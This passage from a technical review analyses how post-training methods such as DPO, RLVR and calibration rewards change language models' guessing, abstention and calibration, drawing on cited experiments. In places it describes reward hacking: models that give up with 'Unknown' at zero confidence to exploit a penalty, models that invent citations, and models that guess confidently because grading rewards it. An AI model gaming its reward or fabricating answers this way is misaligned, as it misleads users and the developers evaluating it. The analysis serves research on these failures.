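L = −ln σ(βΔ) = ln(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

dL/dΔ = −βe^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β/(1 + e^(βΔ))

This derivative is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With β = 0.1, the push towards a larger margin is 0.1/(1 + e¹) ≈ 0.027 when Δ = 10. When Δ = 50, it is 0.1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.0007, which is about 40 times weaker but still not zero.

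In practice the margin stays finite because training stops. Disagreement between annotators would also limit it if the data included all their votes. For example, if three in four annotators preferred y_w, the average loss would be lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.75, or Δ ≈ 11. But a typical dataset records only one choice for each pair, so it has no opposing votes to limit the margin.

### Does a larger margin mean more confidence in false facts?

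Training on human preferences would reward confident errors only with further assumptions. The margin compares two whole responses, and it can grow without the preferred one becoming more likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.20. If the preferred one falls to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001, the margin rises from 0 to ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The lost probability has to go to other responses, one of which might be "I don't know".

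The effect of DPO also depends on the content of the preferred response. If that response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is an invented date, DPO makes the model more likely to abstain. DPO can create confidence in falsehoods only if the preferred responses contain falsehoods, or if the model learns to answer decisively and generalizes this to questions outside the training data.

Huang and colleagues skip a step in their proof. They assume that the frozen model assigns about equal probability to the two responses, then conclude that the gap between the scores of the top two candidates for the first token must grow without limit. But two responses may begin with the same token and differ only later, in which case a larger Δ doesn't require any change at the first token.

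The argument also doesn't explain why DPO would be worse than SFT, since SFT too keeps raising the target token's probability until it reaches 1. For the same token, DPO's gradient is SFT's multiplied by β/(1 + e^(βΔ)), which is always less than β. With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient is less than a tenth as large, although the learning rate and the amount of training also affect how far the model moves.

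Their experiments give the idea some support. They ran DPO on a Mistral 7B assistant for ten passes over the same 3,000 pairs. The gap between the top two first-token scores grew from 3.61 to 4.51. High-probability errors rose from 1,615 before training to 2,409 after eight passes, then fell to 2,137 after ten, even though the gap was still growing.

Shorter runs from the same assistant, with one pass over 3,000 pairs, show how loose the link is.

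| Preference data | β | Gap between top two first-token scores | High-probability errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 3.61 | 1,615 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.10 | 3.90 | 1,630 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.20 | 3.79 | 1,595 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 0.10 | 3.67 | 1,718 |

Among the UltraFeedback runs, those with a larger gap had more errors, as the theory predicts. But with β = 0.20, the model had a larger gap and slightly fewer errors than before training. Training on Anthropic's data increased the gap the least and produced the most errors. The choice of preference data seems to matter at least as much as the size of the gap.

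Qwen3 8B is a clearer exception. Huang and colleagues report that its gap stayed at about 2.20 during DPO, with no runaway growth. They attribute this to the model's high first-token entropy before DPO. That explanation is awkward because they also prove that the margin should run away when the frozen model is very uncertain. Qwen3's entropy of 1.65 was far below the maximum of about 11.9 for its vocabulary, so the exception doesn't refute the proof, but it does show that a loss with no upper limit on the margin needn't produce a large gap during a normal training run.

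The formula therefore shows that DPO has no built-in stopping point. How much confidence this adds, and whether to true or false answers, depends on the data, the starting model and the length of training.

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess before any preference training begins. Suppose the training data contains a question about where a minor poet was born, with the correct town as the answer. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to recall that fact. If it didn't, the example encourages guessing even though the answer is correct, because the model has no basis for choosing that town over another.

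These examples are especially influential because SFT pushes hardest on the facts the model is least sure of. Huang and colleagues show that the push on the target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An answer the model doesn't know, with p = 0.02, therefore gets a push about ten times as large as one it knows, with p = 0.90 (0.98 versus 0.10).

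In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these facts more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give wrong answers that conflicted with its earlier knowledge increased roughly linearly.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied how fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions. The responses tended to follow the pattern of the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. A model produced plausible, specific answers if the answers in those examples were specific, and was more likely to say "I don't know" if that was the answer in the examples. This bears more directly on the guess rate because it concerns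 what a model does when it lacks the answer.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that SFT causes harm through a mismatch between the training answers and the model's knowledge, rather than through imitation itself. That would fit both the good calibration after SFT in *Know When You're Wrong* and the drop in avoidance in the BLOOMz models. The same mismatch can occur in preference training, since the preferred response may come from a person or a stronger model that knows facts the trained model doesn't.

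## Does rewarding correct answers teach models to guess?

When training rewards only correct answers, a model gets no reward for answering "I don't know." In several experiments, reinforcement learning with this kind of reward made models less likely to decline questions, even ones with no answer. The evidence is strongest for mathematics problems with missing information and weaker for ordinary factual questions.

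### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the model scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1/365.

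If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining still earns zero, so answering pays only when

p > k/(1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the best policy is to answer every question. The ability to estimate whether its best answer is likely to be right then does not improve a model's score.

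### The argument from benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist after post-training because most tests use the scoring in the first row. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair response that contains a false statement.

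Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 64 and gives about 36 wrong answers. A developer who picks training recipes by test score will pick the one that produced the guessing model. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination will help while the main benchmarks still favour guessing.

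They would rather change the main benchmarks and put the scoring rule in the prompt. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

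The argument describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but no experiment in the paper shows that models learned to guess this way. Santosh Vempala, who presented the work for Kalai and colleagues, called it "entirely theoretical". Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two empirically.

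Benchmarks also mostly compare finished models, so they influence training only as much as developers aim for high scores. Binary grading may push every company's models towards guessing, but it can't explain why guess rates on AA-Omniscience differed so widely between companies in late 2026.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading argument alongside two other explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and the other is the tendency of human raters to prefer responses that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues respond to the proof with the example of a program that abstains on everything outside a fixed list.

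### From test scores to training rewards

The argument applies most directly to RLVR, where the training reward is often itself a binary grade. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, set out how GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, uses these grades. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and the algorithm gives a response with reward r the score

A = (r − m)/s

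where m is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, five wrong answers and two that say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer scores about 2.65 and each of the other seven scores about −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

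If all eight responses to a problem fail, they get the same reward, so none is reinforced over the others. RLVR therefore doesn't directly reward guessing on problems the model never solves. Any increase in guessing on those problems must carry over from ones the model sometimes solves, where answering is sometimes rewarded and declining never is. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

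### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They rewarded only correct answers, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a speech-length problem that omits the speaking rate.

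All four models declined to answer less often after training, on each of three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems in a set called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax.

They also repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The arrows in the table show the change from ordinary training to this variant. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and MATH-500 contains ordinary solvable problems.

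| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

This is good evidence that the reward matters, because the starting models and the algorithm stayed the same. Three of the models could learn to decline once training sometimes rewarded it. The smallest hardly changed, though it too declined most unanswerable questions when their share of the training problems rose to 30%.

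The study provides less evidence about ordinary factual questions, which test a model's memory rather than its ability to spot missing information. The high refusal rates on SelfAware may also include some excess caution, which the study couldn't detect because all its answerable questions were mathematical. The habit of declining that training removed was also weak to begin with. Before training, the models declined, on average, at most about a fifth of unanswerable questions.

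### Changing what abstention earns

A more direct test varies the reward for "I don't know" and keeps the rest of the training the same. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with multiple-choice medical questions. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B never abstained and got 50.8% of the questions wrong. When the reward was 0.3, it abstained on every question. With the same reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

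The same method failed on open-ended questions because the models wrote "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce. A reward can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, so its behavior before reinforcement learning also matters.

Training can also make a model refuse far more often than the threshold predicts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before they answer, and gave them 0.05 points for refusing. If a wrong answer earns nothing, refusing should be the better choice only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time. Perhaps its early answers were so rarely right that refusing earned more at first, and it then stopped trying to answer. The threshold gives the best policy for a given reward, but reinforcement learning may produce a very different one.

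### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* tested abstention on a much wider range of material, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models.

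Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The researchers made some of these questions by taking standard test problems and deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the problem they had made up.

This result is only indirect evidence about rewards, because developers fine-tuned both reasoning models to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, with no reinforcement learning at that step. The stronger models may have acquired the tendency through rewards and passed it on, but imitation alone could also have produced it, as it may have in the BLOOMz models.

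The Tülu 3 checkpoints give more direct evidence. SFT and DPO raised recall on most kinds of question, and RLVR then lowered it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DPO and RLVR both added high-probability errors, so RLVR had a negative effect on both measures, while DPO improved recall but increased these errors.

The reasoning models' chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than their final answers did, so the models hadn't simply overlooked the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both kinds of model, so part of the failure seems to come from a default of always answering.

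AbstentionBench used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether a response was an abstention, and this judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large average difference, but small differences between models remain uncertain.

### Which training recipes hurt factual accuracy?

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They grouped the models by how they were trained.

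| Recipe | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

They conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it, but the baselines differ between the rows. For the full recipe, they compared Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, which shows the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is itself a post-trained assistant. Of the four models, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model, and it gained 0.6 and 2.7 points.

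The study also measured only accuracy, so an abstention counted the same as a wrong answer. Some failures weren't confident errors. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, sometimes repeated the same line of thought until it ran out of space. The researchers found repeated flawed reasoning in 17.8% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

Calibration followed the same pattern as accuracy. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, which had only SFT.

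They also report that incomplete recipes erase information about uncertainty from a model's internal activity. That claim is doubtful because nine of the ten accuracy figures for their internal test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the benefit of the full recipe as disputed and cites work in which reinforcement learning increased hallucination even after SFT.

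### Confidence during RLVR

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also measured a "positive calibration error", which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests before and after training.

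| Measure | Using token probabilities | Using stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but only one of the two positive calibration errors rose. The ordinary calibration error fell on both measures because the model got more answers right. Under the paper's formula, the positive error can't exceed the ordinary one, yet it does in the first column. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, the rise means that those answers became more overconfident on average, though there may have been fewer of them.

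The drop in AUROC is the more worrying result because, after training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why the goals of accuracy and calibration can conflict. Training for accuracy makes correct responses more likely, which raises average confidence if the model's correct responses tend to be its more confident ones. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to become calibrated. In the experiments, two existing methods that added calibration to the objective reduced calibration error, but their accuracy was 0.9 and 2.8 points lower than that of plain GRPO.

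The proof treats accuracy as fixed, but accuracy rises during training, and this alone can close the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.7 and are right 30% of the time. Average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.50. If training leaves only the more confident responses, average confidence rises to 0.90 and accuracy to 0.70, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20. The conflict holds for a single update that treats accuracy as fixed, but calibration doesn't have to get worse over a whole training run.

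According to a second proof in the paper, the best policy under RLVR puts all its probability on one correct response. But a model that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, so this is only one of many optimal policies.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems. They trained the first by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, the second by reinforcement learning with a binary reward, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies a target for every token. Confidence here means how concentrated the next-token probabilities are.

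The researchers asked whether this confidence could help predict, before the model starts reasoning, which problems it will solve. They also asked whether a program could use the confidence to stop unpromising solutions early and to choose which finished solutions count in the vote on the answer.

| Version | Before: AUROC for solved problems | During: AIME 2024 accuracy, all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy with all votes → most confident 10% |
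|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.594 | – | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

The first and last columns are averages over four tests, while the middle column covers AIME 2024, a hard secondary-school competition. With reinforcement learning, confidence was the worst indicator of correctness before reasoning and the best after it. An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, so the model tended to start with more confidence on problems it would fail. By the end, it usually had more confidence in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. With on-policy distillation, the model's confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for correct ones later in the reasoning.

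The result after reasoning is the encouraging one for abstention, because a model trained with a binary reward can finish a wrong solution with a usable sign that the solution is wrong, even though the reward gave it no incentive to act on that sign. This is consistent with the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues found, since a model can be too confident in all its answers and still be more confident in the right ones.

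The score before reasoning is less reliable because it comes from the first token alone, and many solutions begin with a stock phrase. Li and colleagues also tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

### Guessing, length or missing knowledge?

A reasoning model might make more errors because its training rewarded guessing, because it writes more and so has more chances to be wrong, or because its base model is small and stores fewer facts. The experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

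If rewards cause guessing, changing the reward while keeping model size fixed should change how often a model abstains. Shi and colleagues found this effect in mathematics, and the study of medical questions found it in multiple-choice tests. Neither study tested a large model on obscure factual questions like those in PersonQA.

Naboulsi tested whether rewards affect how often models invent citations, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of fabrications was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in post-trained ones. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, since a model that follows instructions well might also invent citations when asked for them. Base models may also have scored low partly because they often fail to produce citations.

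The same study tested the effect of length. After corrections to the data processing, asking post-trained models for citations increased fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for a longer answer did. Under the original plan, the difference was 12.6 points. Extra text therefore wasn't the main cause. Length also can't explain errors on tests such as SimpleQA, where each question has one short answer.

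The length of the reasoning may matter more than the length of the final answer. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 82% of the time and a chain of 50 steps only 36%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examined 200 errors and traced most of them to wrong reasoning steps. It attributes the errors to a reward that checks only the final answer, so in this account both the length of the reasoning and the reward contribute. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests a narrower cause, that researchers have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code and neglected facts.

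AbstentionBench varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one set of unanswerable problems and got worse on another. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so differences in training reward or model size can't explain the change. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Missing knowledge could explain o4-mini's high error rate on PersonQA, but not its guess rate, which was close to o3's. Most of the comparisons above are also between models with the same number of parameters, though a model could still lose knowledge during training. Yao and colleagues measured how much training had changed the parameters of four models. DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed least, yet its TriviaQA accuracy fell by 20 points, while GLM-4-Z1-32B's changed most and its accuracy rose.

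## Can changing post-training reverse the rise?

Changing the post-training of a model of fixed size can make it much better calibrated and can also make it decline more questions. However, most of the experiments below change how confident a model is, or says it is, and leave the number of wrong answers about the same.

If post-training causes confident errors, changing it while keeping the same base model should reduce them. But a reduction would not prove that post-training caused the errors. Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, as Kalai and colleagues argue, so teaching the model to say "I don't know" would reduce its wrong answers even if earlier post-training had done no harm. Removing a suspected cause, such as a biased reward model, gives better evidence about what caused the errors than adding something new.

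### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept RLVR's one point for a correct answer but also had the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for a poor estimate:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, a measure introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

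Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the model earns p² − (q − p)² on average. This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

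But this reward never makes abstaining worthwhile. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% scores 0.01 on average. RLCR trains a model to state its confidence in its guesses rather than withhold them, so the guess rate could stay at 100%.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had too little information. They trained other copies of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

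| Training and test | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model answered 63% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model with that accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69, which would give readers some warning of wrong answers, but the error rate was about the same, at 37.9% compared with 37.0% for RLVR.

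The new reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

The base model's stated confidence was already poor, with a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. RLVR reduced that error by making the model more accurate, and increased calibration error only on the other datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. The overconfidence that RLCR corrected was therefore mostly present before reinforcement learning began.

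### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Without the point for correctness, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily models learn to do this by training Qwen2.5 3B with 13 reward functions. The table below shows five of them. The second column gives the chance of success below which giving up this way earns more than an honest attempt, and the remaining columns give accuracy after training.

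| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

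With the double penalty, an honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The logarithmic penalty is harsher still, because it has no upper limit for a confident mistake. Under both penalties, the HotpotQA models lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, as expected if they were choosing which questions to give up on. Some wrote "Unknown" and stated zero confidence.

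Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, since they wanted the model to try every question. For anyone who wants fewer guesses, it is partly a success, because abstaining is useful when the model would probably answer wrongly. But training made the model abstain too much on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. It stopped solving even the easy ones, although the same starting model could learn to get over half of them right. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the double penalty had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model got wrong two thirds of the time. The threshold set by a reward therefore does not reliably predict how often the trained model will abstain.

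A safer way to get abstention is to train the model for calibrated confidence and apply a threshold afterwards. Tan and colleagues show that this is closely related to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose, which set a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Suppose the model must state its confidence q before it learns t, and its answer counts only if q is above t. If t is random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more common, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² points on average and a wrong one −q². These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so RLCR in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, and the user can choose one later.

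Rewards that never favour giving up can still push a model towards over- or underconfidence, because some punish overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. The theory mostly predicted which way the trained models would lean, but their accuracy was less predictable. One reward that punished overconfidence heavily produced a model with 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points lower than the model trained for correctness alone, even though in theory the reward gave it no reason to fail on purpose.

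RLCR can also reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it did so on mathematics, which they attribute to using a single reward for both the reasoning and the stated confidence. They instead reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. They also make the confidence target steadier by combining the result for each solution (0 or 1) with the share of sampled solutions to the same problem that are right, such as 62.5% if five of eight are right. Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the accuracy of plain GRPO, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.128. So at least some of the conflict between accuracy and calibration comes from how developers combine the two goals.

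### Correcting the reward model

RLHF allows a more direct test of cause, because reward models are known to favour responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Leng and colleagues tried to train out this bias. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses and made two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. They then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the chosen response and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one.

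Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic. It removes the confidence score from a response, gets a reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

A response with a stated confidence of 90% gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. Neither method requires the right answers.

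The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 46.5% |
| RLHF with confidence requests, ordinary reward model | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 44.1% |
| RLHF with confidence requests, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 47.0% |
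| RLHF with confidence requests, adjusted reward | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 44.6% |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because only the reward model differs. Correcting the reward model cut the calibration error by 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on TruthfulQA. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, the error fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73. This is fairly good evidence that the bias in the reward model had been raising the models' stated confidence. The correction did more than remove that bias, though, because the corrected reward model also learned to favour low confidence on worse responses.

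The improvement came mostly from lower confidence overall. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC was 0.56 with the corrected reward model and 0.58 with either the adjusted reward or ordinary RLHF, so neither change made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both modified methods also treat a high reward as a sign of a good answer. If a persuasive wrong answer gets a high reward, they train the model to be confident in it.

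The corrections did little harm elsewhere. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the model got 8.05 after training with the corrected reward model and 8.00 after ordinary RLHF.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave reinforcement learning unchanged and add a short round of SFT at the end. When *Know When You're Wrong* did this with Qwen3 4B, calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%. Unlike the corrected reward models, this training also improved the separation between right and wrong answers, raising the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

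More reinforcement learning on the same data lowered the calibration error only to 0.135, and DPO lowered it to 0.117. Only DPO's AUROC got worse, falling to 0.785, although the paper's abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence.

The source of the training examples made a large difference. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions supplied with a set of grade-school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%. Using the model's own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%.

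On trivia questions answered from memory, calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.050, but accuracy slipped from 54.2% to 52.5%. However, software could now use the model's confidence to decide when to look up documents. In one test, a program did so only when the model's confidence in its answer was below a threshold. Before SFT, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%. Looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

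### A cap on the DPO margin

Because DPO's loss always rewards a larger margin Δ between the preferred and rejected responses, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it:

L = −ln σ(min(βΔ, M))

Once βΔ reaches M, a larger margin no longer reduces the loss, so training stops increasing it for that pair. M is 3.8 when the frozen reference model is certain of its next token and lower when it is uncertain. The researchers ran both versions of DPO on a Mistral 7B assistant and counted high-probability errors.

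| Passes over the data | Errors, ordinary DPO | Errors, capped DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth of ten passes, in what the researchers call a stress test. After one pass, the cap made almost no difference. In the other three single-pass comparisons, which used different starting models, the largest reduction was 10.8%, from 102 errors to 91.

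The cap mainly helps by keeping long DPO runs from adding more of these errors. It removes few of the errors that earlier post-training had added. The assistant made 1,615 of them before this training, and ten capped passes removed 135, or about 8%. The Mistral base model made fewer than 100. Even with the cap, the calibration error rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

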